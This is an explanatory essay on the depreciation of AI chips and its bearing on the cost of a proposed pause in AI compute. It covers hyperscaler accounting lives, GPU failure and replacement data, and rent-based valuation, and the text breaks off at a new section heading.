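# How the depreciation of AI chips affects the cost of a pause

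## What is depreciation, and why would it matter to a pause in AI?

Depreciation is how companies account for things they buy once and use for years. A firm that buys a delivery van spreads the price over the years it expects to drive the van, subtracting a share from each year's profit instead of the whole price when it pays. In everyday use, depreciation also means the fall in the van's resale value, which can differ greatly from the amount the firm subtracts.

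Both senses matter for AI chips, which are expensive and lose value quickly. They also matter for proposals to pause AI development, because a government that ordered chips switched off for a year or two would use up part of the time in which those chips can earn back their price. How much it would use up depends on how long a chip stays worth running, which is disputed, and on whether newer chips keep arriving while the old ones are off.

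### The chips and their owners

An AI accelerator ("chip" for short) is a processor built for the arithmetic of AI, which is mostly multiplying large tables of numbers. The best known are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs). Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the world's supply of computing power, also counts AMD's GPUs, Google's tensor processing units (TPUs), Amazon's Trainium and Inferentia chips, and Huawei's AI chips.

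Five companies held an estimated 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. They are Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, known as the hyperscalers because of the size of their data centers. Epoch measures compute by converting each chip into the number of Nvidia H100s, a widely used model from 2022, that would have the same peak rate of 8-bit calculation. The percentage is approximate because chips differ in how much of their peak speed they reach on real work, and the data miss some owners. Google is the largest single owner, with around 25% of all compute sold since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* About three quarters of that is its own chips, called TPUs. The other hyperscalers rely mainly on Nvidia.

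The smaller owners include neoclouds, companies such as CoreWeave that mainly rent out AI chips and often borrow to buy them. Nvidia groups its sales to AI clouds with those to industry and other businesses. This group's purchases nearly tripled in the year to October 2026, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of the company's filing. The neoclouds' share may therefore be growing, and the hyperscalers' share may have fallen below 71%.

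Most developers of frontier AI do not own the chips they use to train and run their models (Epoch AI, *AI Chip Owners*). The loss in hardware value from a pause aimed at developers would therefore fall partly on the companies that rent chips to them. Rental contracts would determine how the loss was divided between the developers and the chips' owners.

The owners' spending on chips has to be estimated, because they report capital expenditure, which is money spent on long-lived assets of every kind. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up the 2026 guidance of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft and gets $720–740 billion. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) gets $828 billion by taking the top of each company's range and adding SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. Neither total includes Oracle, and both include much more than chips. For instance,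 Amazon's cloud division accounted for only $51.1 billion of the $78.7 billion the company spent in the third quarter.

Alphabet, which gives the most useful breakdown, put about 65% of its third-quarter spending on technical infrastructure into servers and networking equipment, and the rest into data centers. If the other three companies split their spending the same way, the four together would spend roughly $475 billion on servers and networking this year. That figure overstates spending on AI chips because it includes ordinary servers and Amazon's spending outside its cloud business.

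An estimate based on Nvidia's sales is lower. Nvidia reported data-center revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter ended October 25, 2026, up 110% from a year earlier, and secwatch.observer lists $60.1 billion of it under "Hyperscale". Four quarters of hyperscale revenue at that level would total about $240 billion, which leaves out what the hyperscalers spend on chips they design themselves. At the current rate, the largest owners are probably spending between $240 billion and $475 billion a year on AI chips and the equipment around them.

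The four companies have also done most of their capital spending recently. By Fitzgerald's count, they have spent a little over $2 trillion in their whole history, about a quarter of it in the first nine months of 2026. If a pause began now, their chips would be very new on average, and most of the chips' cost would not yet have been recorded as depreciation.

### How straight-line depreciation works

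Companies usually use straight-line depreciation, which means they record an equal share of the cost as an expense each year. If a chip costs $40,000 and will be worth nothing at the end of its useful life, the annual expense is $6,667 over six years or $13,333 over three. The chip's book value is what the company paid for it minus the depreciation recorded so far.

| End of year | Book value, six-year schedule | Book value, three-year schedule |
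|---|---|---|
| 0 (purchase) | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| 1 | $33,333 | $26,667 |
| 2 | $26,667 | $13,333 |
| 3 | $20,000 | $0 |
| 4 | $13,333 | $0 |
| 5 | $6,667 | $0 |
| 6 | $0 | $0 |

Total depreciation is $40,000 on either schedule, so the choice of schedule doesn't change total profit, but it can make a large difference to the profit reported in a single year. Suppose the chip brings in $15,000 a year after electricity and upkeep. Its owner reports a first-year profit of $8,333 on the six-year schedule, but only $1,667 on the three-year schedule. If the chip keeps earning for six years, the total profit of a company using the three-year schedule catches up in the last three, when it has no depreciation left to charge. If the chip stops earning after three years, a company using the six-year schedule has overstated its profits and still carries $20,000 on its books for the chip.

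Depreciation is a non-cash charge. The $40,000 left the company's bank account when it bought the chip, and the yearly $6,667 is a record of money already spent. In the third quarter of 2026, Alphabet's capital expenditure was $51.4 billion, and its free cash flow (cash from operations less capital spending) fell to minus $9.1 billion. Very little of that spending will have reduced its profits yet. Depreciation charges on the servers it bought that quarter will continue until about 2032.

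Switching a chip off during a pause saves electricity, which is a cash cost, but does not recover any of the purchase price. The owner's loss from the pause is the net rent they never collect, not the depreciation charge. Net rent is what the chip earns in a period less the cash cost of running it. The owner paid $40,000 in order to collect that rent, so adding depreciation on the idle chip to the lost rent counts much of the same money twice. A neocloud that bought its chips on credit must also keep repaying its loans in cash, whether or not the chips are running.

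### Three meanings of "life"

Arguments about how long AI chips last often go wrong because "life" can mean any of three things.

Useful life is the period over which a company's accounts assume that it will use an asset. Managers estimate this period, and a chip doesn't stop working when it ends. Alphabet generally uses six years for its servers and networking equipment, and the other hyperscalers use five or six. Critics, including the investor Michael Burry, say that two or three years would be more accurate. Alphabet's data center buildings have useful lives of seven to 40 years, so an idle year uses up a much smaller share of most buildings' lives than of a chip's.

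A chip's physical life is the time until it fails or its owner can no longer maintain it. This can differ from the period over which its owner depreciates it in the accounts, because a chip may still run well after its book value reaches zero, or may fail in its first month.

A chip's economic life is how long it earns more than it costs to run, counting the value of the space and power it occupies as a cost. Suppose an old chip brings in $5,000 a year and uses $2,000 of electricity and upkeep, leaving a net rent of $3,000. If the data center has no spare power, and a newer chip in the same slot would clear $9,000 a year after covering its own purchase price, keeping the old chip costs the owner $6,000 a year. The old chip's economic life is over, although it still works and makes money. If the owner instead has spare power and cannot get new chips, the same old chip is worth running for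 years more. Economic life therefore depends less on the chip itself than on the availability of power and newer chips, which a pause could change.

This kind of decline is usually called obsolescence, a loss of value caused by better or cheaper alternatives rather than wear. It is also the main reason why book value and market value diverge. After two years on a six-year schedule, the $40,000 chip has a book value of $26,667. If buyers of used chips would pay only $15,000, its economic depreciation (the actual fall in its value) is $25,000, while the accounts have recorded $13,333. When chips are scarce, a used one can instead sell for more than its book value. Companies have to take a special write-down, called an impairment, only when they can no longer expect to recover the book value, not each time the second-hand price changes.

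### The pause in question

These terms matter here because of a proposal by Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain. His January 2025 essay *d/acc* asks what regulation he would support if the risk from AI were high and superintelligence perhaps five years away. His first answer is legal liability for the harm that AI does. If that proved too weak, he would want governments to be able to cut the world's available compute by roughly 90 to 99% for one to two years at a critical moment, to buy time to prepare. He argues that a year of work in "wartime mode" can be worth a hundred years of complacency.

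Buterin mentions two ways to build such a switch. One is to make owners register their hardware and prove where it is. The other is to fit industrial AI hardware with a trusted component that lets it keep running only if it receives a signature every week from each of three major international bodies. The signatures would not be specific to any device, so nobody could authorize one machine without authorizing all of them, and owners could not exempt their most profitable chips. Since manufacturers would install the component in new hardware, a pause that relied on it would switch off the newest chips, which have the most value left to lose. Older chips without the component would have to be controlled some other way.

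Buterin acknowledges that his plan leaves consumer hardware alone and is a stopgap, because a task that needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop five years later. He argues that merely having the ability to pause would do developers little harm, which is plausible. But he does not estimate what an actual pause would cost the owners of the chips, or say whether factories would keep making new ones during it.

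As of early December 2026, no government has ordered a pause in AI. Current proposals are mostly about pacing, which means slowing the growth of AI's abilities, rather than switching off chips already in place. The prospect of pacing is real enough that Fitzgerald allows for it in a spending forecast. Fitzgerald thinks the four big spenders will likely spend a trillion dollars in 2027, "barring some serious 'pacing' of the AI market".

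A pause of one to two years would take up between a sixth and a third of a chip's six-year life, or $6,667 to $13,333 of the price of a $40,000 chip. If the chip's true life is three years, the pause would take up between one third and two thirds of it, or $13,333 to $26,667. This is why the argument over accounting estimates of chip life matters to the cost of a pause. The calculation is crude, because it treats every year of a chip's life as equally valuable and every idle year as permanently lost.

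Whether an idle year is permanently lost depends on what happens in the rest of the industry, and the word "pause" covers three different cases.

- In an idle-only pause, owners switch off their existing chips while manufacturers go on designing and making newer generations.
- In a production halt, the chips are off and nobody makes any more, but engineers continue to design later generations.
- In a full freeze, the chips are off and both production and design stop.

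If a two-year pause only idles existing chips, a chip that is switched back on has to compete with two years' output of better chips. If the pause also halts chip production, better designs will exist by the end, but factories won't yet have made them in quantity. If the pause stops design work too, the chip will compete with the same chips as when it was switched off.

A chip's value lies in the years during which it is worth running, and a chip left idle by a pause may lose some of those years permanently. By comparison, an owner who shuts a mine for two years has to wait for the income but can still dig up the ore later. How many years an idle chip loses depends on what else stops during the pause.

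## How long do the owners' accounts say the chips last?

The biggest owners of AI chips depreciate most of their servers over five to six years, although Microsoft gives only a range of two to six. None of them publishes a separate useful life for AI chips, which count as part of the servers that hold them.

Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet raised the useful life of servers in their accounts from three years to four in 2020 or 2021, and the table shows what they and three other owners have done since. Each dollar amount is the difference the new life made to the first year's result. The amounts for Amazon and Meta come from company filings collected in Hudson Labs' *Amazon Server and Networking Equipment Useful Life Changes* and *Meta's Server Useful Life Went 4 to 5 to 5.5 Years*. Most of the current lives come from Sean's *GPU Depreciation Explained* (2026), which compares the latest annual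 reports.

| Owner (current life of servers) | Change | Stated reason | First-year effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon (five to six years) | January 2022: servers from four years to five, networking equipment from five to six | Better hardware, software and data center design | Depreciation −$3.6bn, net income +$2.8bn |
| Amazon | January 2024: servers from five years to six | As in 2022 | Depreciation −$3.2bn, net income +$2.5bn |
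| Amazon | January 2025: some servers and networking equipment from six years to five | Faster technological development, particularly in AI | Depreciation +$1.4bn, net income −$1.0bn |
| Microsoft (two to six years) | July 2022: servers and network equipment from four years to six | More efficient operation thanks to software, and advances in technology | Operating income +$3.7bn (company forecast) |
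| Alphabet (generally six years) | January 2023: servers from four years to six, some network equipment from five to six | Internal assessment | Depreciation −$3.9bn, net income +$3.0bn |
| Meta (five to 5.5 years) | 2022: from four years to 4.5, then to five | — | — |
| Meta | January 2025: most servers and network equipment to 5.5 years | Internal assessment | Depreciation −$2.9bn, net income +$2.6bn |
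| Oracle (six years) | 2023: to five years | — | — |
| Oracle | June 2024: servers and networking equipment from five years to six | Internal assessment | — |
| CoreWeave (six years) | January 2023: from five years to six | — | Total expenses −$20m |

The current lives come from annual reports for financial years that ended between December 2025 and June 2026. The newest changes to server lives in those reports took effect on 1 January 2025, when Amazon shortened the lives of some of its servers and Meta lengthened the lives of most of its servers. Companies usually make such changes at the start of a financial year, so the next ones at Amazon, Alphabet, Meta or CoreWeave would most likely take effect in January 2027.

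In internal memos that became public in April 2026, Meta said it would run some servers, but not AI servers, for seven years instead of the usual six because memory chips were scarce. The memos are probably about how long Meta keeps machines running, not how it depreciates them, since its accounts use at most 5.5 years. CTech, however, describes the change as an extension of useful life.

### How a company chooses a life

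Managers estimate how long a server will last, because no accounting rule sets its life. They base the estimate on how long earlier equipment lasted, how they plan to use the new equipment and how soon they expect something better to replace it. Auditors check that the estimate is reasonable, but several different estimates can be reasonable for the same server. Amazon reviews its estimates "on an ongoing basis".

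The reasons companies give for their estimates are mostly about running servers well. When Microsoft went from four years to six in July 2022, it cited software that had made its equipment more efficient to operate, according to Hudson Labs' *Microsoft Extended Server Useful Life From 4 to 6 Years*. That change came before the boom in AI spending and was based almost entirely on experience with ordinary servers. The record for AI chips is still short, since the Nvidia H100 came out in 2022 and nobody has yet run one for six years.

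Managers also have a motive to prefer a long life. The Star's *Meta accounting move on AI servers to boost profit this year* (2025) quotes Ravi Gomatam of the accounting firm Zion Research Group, who said that a company may have legitimate reasons to extend server life, but that doing so also raises short-term profit. Meta's chief financial officer, Susan Li, presented the longer lives to investors as an efficiency gain. They may reflect a real gain if Meta does use its servers for longer, but the $2.9 billion cut in depreciation is only an accounting effect.

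### Why a change affects only later years

Accountants treat a change to a chip's useful life as a change in an estimate, not as the correction of an error, so the company doesn't restate its past accounts. It spreads the chip's remaining book value over the new remaining life.

Suppose a company has depreciated a $40,000 server for three years on a five-year schedule. The server's book value is $16,000, and the company would charge $8,000 in each of the next two years. If it switches to a six-year schedule, it charges $5,333 in each of the next three years instead. Its profit is then $2,667 higher in years four and five, and $5,333 lower in year six, than under the five-year schedule.

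The reduction in depreciation from a longer assumed life shrinks as old equipment passes the end of its former schedule, unless the company keeps buying more. Amazon's move to a six-year life cut its depreciation by $897 million in the first quarter of 2024, but by only $760 million in the third.

The effects in the table can't be meaningfully added together, because each compares two depreciation schedules for a single year and a different set of equipment, and the companies don't all measure the effect in the same way. Amazon's $1.4 billion includes equipment it acquired during 2025. Meta's $2.9 billion counts only equipment in service at the end of 2024, so the full effect of its longer lives on 2025 profit was probably larger. Meta's depreciation and amortization for 2025 was $18.3 billion, and would have been at least $21.2 billion with the old lives.

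The same one-year change now has a much larger effect than it did a few years ago because the owners have so much more equipment. CoreWeave saved only $20 million in 2023 by depreciating its servers over six years instead of five. By August 2026 it had $46.7 billion of property and equipment, mostly GPUs, according to Fortune (2026). If $40 billion of that were new servers already in use, going back to five years would add about $1.3 billion a year to its expenses, or $333 million a quarter. CoreWeave lost $626 million in the second quarter of 2026, so its loss would have been about 50% larger.

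### Amazon's reversal

Amazon is the only one of the six that has shortened a server life since 2020. Hudson Labs lists recent changes at seven companies of various sizes, and Amazon's is the only cut among them. Most of the others, such as the payroll software company Paycom, are not large owners of AI chips, so their decisions to lengthen server lives are weak evidence of how long AI chips last. In its *Form 10-K* for 2025, the annual report it files with US regulators, Amazon attributes its cut to the "increased pace of technology development", particularly in AI and machine learning.

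On the same day, Amazon raised the maximum estimated useful life of its heavy equipment, which mostly supports its warehouses and data centers, from 10 years to 13. It evidently did not think everything in a data center was aging faster.

Amazon does not disclose how much equipment it moved to a five-year life, but an extra $1.4 billion of depreciation implies equipment that cost at most $42 billion, on average over the year. Cutting a new server's life from six years to five raises the yearly charge from a sixth of its cost to a fifth, an increase of one thirtieth of its cost. The increase is larger for a server that is already partly depreciated, because the company has less time left to charge the remainder.

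The extra charge rose from $217 million in the first quarter to about $500 million in the fourth, which raises the limit to roughly $60 billion by the end of 2025. Amazon must have been adding equipment to the five-year group, because the extra charge on a fixed set of servers would not grow like this. It is unclear whether the group includes all of Amazon's AI chips or only some.

Amazon also retired some servers and networking equipment early, and took a charge of about $920 million for it at the end of 2024. When a company decides to stop using equipment before its depreciation schedule ends, it has to write off the remaining book value by the new retirement date. For a $40,000 server halfway through a six-year schedule, this means charging $20,000 by the retirement date instead of $6,667 a year for three more years.

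The investment newsletter Behind the Balance Sheet takes the write-down as a sign that six years was too long, which was clearly true for the equipment concerned. But the charge was only about 0.4% of the $252.7 billion of property and equipment on Amazon's books at the end of 2024, and it may have had little to do with AI chips. A company short of power or space might scrap old ordinary servers to make room for new AI ones.

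Amazon and Meta changed their estimates in opposite directions in January 2025, but ended up within about half a year of each other. After the changes, Amazon used five years for some equipment and six for the rest, while Meta used 5.5 years for most servers. Meta had started from a lower estimate of five years, up from four after two half-year increases in 2022, according to The Stack. Both companies' estimates are well above the two or three years that critics propose, which a later section examines.

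### Microsoft's longer-lived buildings

In July 2026, Microsoft announced an increase in the useful lives of its data centers and office buildings from 15 years to 25, citing its operating history and how it expects to use them. The life of its servers stayed the same, so the change does not affect the depreciation of its chips. On the company's earnings call, chief financial officer Amy Hood said that the change would have only a minimal benefit for operating income in the financial year to June 2027 (Microsoft, 2026).

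It had a much larger effect on reported capital spending, because of how companies classify leases. Microsoft rents many of its data centers. It counts finance leases, which accountants treat much like purchases with borrowed money, as capital expenditure, but not operating leases, which are closer to ordinary rent. One test for a finance lease is whether it covers the major part of the building's remaining economic life, which companies commonly take to mean at least 75%. A 15-year lease covers all of a 15-year life but only 60% of a 25-year one, so it counts as capital expenditure under the shorter life but not under the longer one, unless it meets one of the other tests.

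In April, Microsoft told investors to expect about $190 billion of capital spending in calendar 2026. In July it lowered the figure to about $175 billion but said its investment plans were otherwise unchanged. Fitzgerald records a further cut to $170 billion in October, which reflected late deliveries of capacity from other companies. Estimates of chip purchases based on capital spending should treat the two cuts differently, because the first has no bearing on chips. In the quarter before the change, roughly two thirds of Microsoft's $41 billion of capital spending went on short-lived assets, mainly GPUs and ordinary processors.

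The change slightly reduces the accounting cost of a pause. A year of idleness now uses up 4% of the accounting life of a new Microsoft data center, down from 6.7%.

### What the filings leave out

The owners don't directly disclose in their filings how much they paid for AI chips, when they bought them or over how many years they depreciate them. We would need all three to work out from the accounts how much value a pause would put at risk.

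The companies group AI chips with ordinary servers, and usually with networking equipment too. Amazon lists servers and networking equipment on a single line, with a life of five to six years. Microsoft's *Form 10-K* for the year to June 2026 has a similar line with a range of two to six years, so annual depreciation on a $40,000 server could be anywhere from $6,667 to $20,000. Microsoft does not disclose where its AI chips fall in that range. Oracle's *Organization and Significant Accounting Policies* for the year to May 2026 gives a single range, from one to 40 years, for all of the company's property. Oracle gives a six-year life for servers in a footnote to the previous year's property table, reproduced by edgar.tools (2025).

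The owners do not publish the ages of their servers either. Analysts sometimes estimate the age of a company's equipment from the share of its original cost that has been depreciated so far. This method gives little information about the age of Oracle's chips, because Oracle's total includes buildings that it depreciates over as long as 40 years. In May 2025 the share was 38%, leaving out land and equipment not yet in use. If everything in the total had a six-year life, the average age would be a little over two years.

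Companies start depreciating chips and other equipment only when it is ready for use. Until then, they record its cost as construction in progress. Oracle's construction in progress almost tripled in a year, from $5.6 billion to $16.5 billion in May 2025, and was mostly computer equipment that it had yet to build and deploy in its data centers. Newer chips can make such equipment obsolete before it is ready for use, but the accounts show no depreciation during that time.

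A new American accounting standard will help a little by requiring companies to show how much depreciation is included in each main expense line, such as cost of revenue or research and development. Microsoft and Oracle must both apply it in their annual reports for fiscal 2028, which ends in mid-2028 for both. But the standard does not require companies to separate AI chips from other servers, so estimates of what a pause would cost will still have to rely on outside evidence about the chips, including how often they fail and what people will pay to rent or buy used ones.

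## How long do the chips physically last, and does switching them off preserve them?

Most AI chips probably last longer than their owners want to run them. Operators that have published replacement figures replaced less than 1% of their chips a year. The figure of 9% a year often quoted in news reports measures something else.

### Where the 9% figure comes from

The figure comes from Meta's training of its Llama 3 405B model on 16,384 Nvidia H100s. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 47 planned and 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of the training. Meta attributed 148 of the unexpected ones to faulty GPUs and 72 to the GPUs' high-bandwidth memory, which sits in stacks beside the processor.

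Shilov's *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short* scaled this up to an annual failure rate of about 9%, apparently by dividing 220 interruptions by 16,384 chips and multiplying by 365/54. In December 2025, Duffy's *The big wrinkle in the multitrillion-dollar AI buildout* quoted the same figure from the data scientist David Bader as the share of GPUs that will fail in a year.

But Meta was counting interruptions to a training job, not dead chips. All the GPUs in such a job work in step, so a fault in one can force the whole job to restart. The fault may be a memory error that a reset clears, and one bad chip can cause several interruptions. Only three interruptions in the 54 days needed significant work by staff, and software handled the rest. The 9% is probably much too high, though it isn't a strict upper limit on replacements, because Meta may also have swapped out chips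 during planned maintenance.

The interruption rate also depends on how well the owner runs the cluster. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026), also from Meta, describes a recurring job on about 32,000 GPUs that had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. Faulty GPU compute was once the top cause, but it fell to fourth, with 7.4% of interruptions, after engineers dealt with specific faults and isolated malfunctioning chips more aggressively. GPU memory caused another 22.9%. If each server held eight GPUs, the job had about nine interruptions a day, nearly three of them from GPU compute or memory. Those two causes would then account for about 1,000 interruptions a year, equivalent to 3% of the chips, which is a third of the rate in the Llama 3 run.

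### How many chips operators replace

Replacement records are better evidence, but there are few of them. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Patke and colleagues, 2025) covers Delta, a system at the US National Center for Supercomputing Applications. Its operators replaced four of 448 A100s (the generation before the H100) in 895 days, or about 0.4% a year, and two of 608 H100s in 146 days, or about 0.8% a year. The chips had more than 12,000 logged errors over the same periods, so very few errors led to a replacement.

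Six replacements is a small number to generalize from. Only two were among the H100s, so their true replacement rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1% to 3% a year. Delta's chips were also used less heavily than many commercial ones. Average utilization was 51% for the A100s and 41% for the H100s, compared with the 60–70% that Shilov gives for AI work at cloud providers.

Oak Ridge National Laboratory has a much larger record from Summit, a supercomputer with 27,756 Nvidia V100s, the generation before the A100. *Understanding GPU Memory Corruption at Extreme Scale* (Oles, Schmedding et al., 2024) examines Summit's logs from January 2020 to May 2022, mainly for double-bit errors, in which two bits of the same memory word flip and the chip can detect the damage but not correct it. Summit had 295 of these errors, on only 112 chips, and they did not become more frequent over time. Of the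 33 chips with more than one such error, Oak Ridge decommissioned 11. The study covers only memory errors, so it can't give an overall replacement rate, but it suggests that the memory of a large fleet can go years without visibly wearing out.

Summit's predecessor, Titan, did worse. Of the 19,319 Titan GPUs that *SSH-Net* (2026) analyzes, 22% (4,220) had one of two serious types of failure during the machine's service. Both types were signs of failing resistors on the GPU board, according to *A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data* (2023), and often led to replacement. A single bad component can therefore shorten the lives of thousands of chips, and one model's reliability doesn't guarantee another's. Even so, Goedecke, in *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, reads the survival data as showing that over 95% of the GPUs in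 Titan's coolest positions survived for three years.

The main evidence on the other side comes from IBM. *ReviveMoE* (2026) reports that IBM's AI clusters had hardware failure rates of 2–5% a month, and that many failures required repair by the vendor. This rate covers hardware in general, and GPUs are only part of a server. If IBM was counting eight-GPU servers, and a single GPU caused each failure, the rate would be 3–7.5% per GPU per year. Some of those GPUs would have been repaired and returned to use.

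The table shows how many chips would be left after six years at each of these rates, if every counted event had destroyed a chip and the rate stayed constant.

| Record | Event counted | Rate per chip per year | Chips left after six years |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, H100s | Interruptions from GPU or its memory | 9% | 57% |
| *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* | Interruptions from GPU or its memory | 3% | 83% |
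| Cui and colleagues, H100s | Replacements | 0.8% | 95% |
| Cui and colleagues, A100s | Replacements | 0.4% | 98% |

Even if the 9% figure is right, more than half of the chips would still be working at the end of a six-year schedule. This assumes a constant failure rate, which is the weakest assumption here because failures could become more common in the later years. The H100 is too new for anyone to have observed whether they do.

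### Do these results apply to newer chips?

Nvidia's current chips draw more power than the V100 or A100, and owners increasingly cool them with liquid. The higher power is a better reason for doubt than the liquid cooling, since Summit's V100s were also water-cooled. On Summit, double-bit errors tended to follow large swings in a chip's power use over the previous 15 minutes, while temperature seemed to matter little. AI training produces such swings in many chips at once. When all the GPUs in Meta's Llama 3 training run paused together, for example to save their progress, the data center's power use could change by tens of megawatts.

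Cui and colleagues found that uncorrectable memory errors were 3.2 times as frequent per chip on the H100 as on the A100. They attributed this to the H100's larger memory. Several other parts of the H100 were more reliable than the A100's.

There is little public data on Blackwell, the generation after the H100. According to the unsigned web page *GPU Useful Life*, the analyst Dylan Patel claims that 15% of deployed Blackwell GPUs have to go back to the manufacturer. This claim is second-hand, and the page describes the failures as early ones that testing can screen out. If so, the 15% figure reflects manufacturing defects rather than how long a working chip lasts.

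New hardware often becomes more reliable after a bad start. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026) describes Meta's first large deployment of AMD's MI350X chips for training. As engineers fixed problems that appeared only at scale, the chips' rate of training failures fell to less than half its peak. It is now approaching the rate for Meta's Nvidia chips.

Most faults probably don't kill newer chips either. Delta's replacement rates may not apply to them, though, and I would not be surprised if the rate were several times higher in a heavily used Blackwell rack.

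### The claim that chips last one to three years

This claim has a weak source. Shilov took it from a social media post by Tech Fund, a pseudonymous investor, quoting an unnamed person described as a principal architect for generative AI at Alphabet. Shilov could not verify who the person was. Goedecke suspects the quote came from Tegus, a company that pays industry insiders hundreds of dollars an hour to answer questions, which gives them a reason to sound confident.

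The architect's words also changed as others repeated them. In the version Goedecke reproduces, the architect describes constant high utilization "for a year or two" and guesses a lifespan of "three years at most". The "year or two" seems to be the period of heavy use, but Shilov's article gives it as the typical lifespan. BGR's *The Reason Why Data Center GPUs Have Such Short Lifespans* relies on the same anonymous quote.

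Several companies have described chips that lasted much longer. Google has said it has eight-year-old TPUs running at full utilization, and the head of Amazon's cloud business said in February 2026 that it had never retired an A100 server (both quoted by Goedecke). Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, told investors in late 2025 that GPUs shipped six years earlier were still fully utilized, according to Duffy. These companies benefit when people believe chips last, and none of the statements gives the share of chips that survived. An A100 server can also stay in service after its owner replaces some of its GPUs. But the statements are good evidence that three years is not a physical limit.

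### Why owners retire working chips

Owners often retire working chips to free space, power or staff time for newer ones. Oak Ridge National Laboratory replaced its Titan supercomputer with Summit although Titan could have kept running. The lab planned to shut Summit down at the start of 2024, partly because floor space was limited. It kept Summit for most of another year because staff thought it could still do more, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Summit supercomputer has life extended by 12 months*. Summit's V100 chips stopped work that November after almost six years, Data Center Dynamics reported in *Oak Ridge National Laboratory to retire Summit supercomputer in November 2024*.

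Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026) built a cluster from 128 second-hand V100s and used it to run language models for a year. They stress-tested the chips first, discarded the unsuitable ones and kept 10% extra as spares. The result is encouraging about how long the chips physically last, but because they were screened first, it doesn't show how many used V100s were already faulty. The old chips also use so much electricity for the work they do that the cluster makes economic sense only where power is cheap.

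Cao and colleagues estimate that chips are typically retired about three years after shipment, in line with manufacturers' warranties. This can't be true of every owner, since Summit ran for six years and Amazon still has A100s, which first went on sale in 2020. Warranty length may still explain some three-year estimates, because the end of a warranty is a natural time to reconsider old equipment.

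A chip is also useful only while current AI programs run well on it, which depends on the manufacturer and on the people who write those programs. Kress credited CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its GPUs, with keeping the six-year-old chips busy. Cao and colleagues wrote their own program for running models on V100s, because the standard ones rely on faster connections between chips than the V100 has. An owner with a few hundred old chips might not think it worthwhile to write one.

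### What switching off would save

Chips fail partly because of use. Current and heat slowly degrade their circuits, and repeated heating and cooling strains their connections. Cui and colleagues note that this strain can loosen a GPU from the motherboard, so that the server can no longer access it. Oles and colleagues found that chips on Summit that had worked harder over their lifetimes were somewhat more prone to memory errors, though the evidence for this was weaker than for the effect of recent power swings.

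A pause would stop most of this wear, provided owners cut the power completely. Of the 166 double-bit errors that Oles and colleagues treated as independent, 72 occurred on chips that showed no sign of being used by the current job. Chips left on but idle would presumably continue to have some of these errors.

Other kinds of ageing continue while the chips are off. If a chip with a three-year warranty runs for one year and then sits idle for two, the warranty will have expired when the chip restarts, unless the manufacturer extends it. During an idle-only pause, suppliers would also keep shifting software work and spare parts to newer generations. Liquid-cooled racks need some maintenance even when off, because neglected coolant can corrode them.

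The saving from reduced wear is small compared with the price of the chip. At Delta's H100 replacement rate of 0.8% a year, switching off a $40,000 chip avoids an expected loss of at most $320 a year. At 3% it avoids up to $1,200, and at 9% up to $3,600. All three are well below the chip's annual depreciation of $6,667 under a six-year schedule. They are overestimates because they value a failed chip at its full original price and because some of the avoided failures will happen after the restart.

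Reduced wear could also let a chip run to a later date, but only if wear would otherwise have ended its use. Suppose an owner buys a chip in January 2026 and expects to scrap it in January 2032 to make room for a better one. If a pause keeps it off throughout 2027 and 2028, it reaches 2032 with four years of wear instead of six. The owner benefits from the reduced wear only by running the chip past 2032 or selling it to someone who will. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much better the newer chips are by then.

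## How fast does a working chip lose value?

A working chip is worth what it will earn from now on, less the cost of running it. The rent for Nvidia's H100 on one-year contracts fell from about $3.05 an hour in early 2023 to $1.70 in October 2025, then regained about half of the loss by April 2026.

### Value as future rent

The OECD's *Measuring Capital* (2009), a manual for national statisticians, values a machine by adding up what its services will be worth in each remaining year, with later years counting for less. For a chip, the formula is:

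V = N₁/(1 + r) + N₂/(1 + r)² + … + Nₙ/(1 + r)ⁿ

V is the chip's value today, N₁ is its net rent over the coming year, and n is the number of years left in its economic life. The discount rate, r, is the yearly return the owner could earn on other investments. The last term also includes anything the owner will get for the chip at the end of that life.

A chip's economic depreciation over a year is its value V at the start of the year minus its value at the end. If rents turn out as expected, this equals the year's net rent minus the discount rate r times the starting value. The table applies this formula to a $40,000 chip with a discount rate of 10%.

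| End of year | Net rent during the year | Value of future rents | Book value, six-year schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (purchase) | – | $39,900 | $40,000 |
| 1 | $15,000 | $28,900 | $33,333 |
| 2 | $12,000 | $19,800 | $26,667 |
| 3 | $9,000 | $12,700 | $20,000 |
| 4 | $7,000 | $7,000 | $13,333 |
| 5 | $5,000 | $2,700 | $6,667 |
| 6 | $3,000 | $0 | $0 |

The chip loses $11,000 of value in its first year and $2,700 in its last. The accounts use the correct lifespan but spread the loss evenly, so they overstate the chip's value for most of its life.

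The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) estimates depreciation from resale prices where it can, and finds that a constant percentage loss each year usually fits them better than a constant dollar loss. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) uses BEA's conversion for equipment to turn a six-year server life into a loss of about 24% of the remaining value each year. The paper is mainly about AI models, which lose value far faster. A leading model's share of revenue on one large marketplace falls by 96% in its first year, mostly because customers move to rivals' newer models. But a chip can run the newer models too, so it doesn't become obsolete along with the old one.

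The OECD distinguishes between the value an asset loses through ageing and changes in the price of the whole class of asset. In its example, a machine costs $40.12 new and is worth $32.12 a year later, when a new one costs $40.92. The OECD counts the $8.80 gap as depreciation and treats the $0.80 rise in the price of new machines separately. An owner cares about the total, a loss of $8. A general rise in chip rents, like the one in 2026, can outweigh the loss from a year's ageing.

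### When a working chip is no longer worth running

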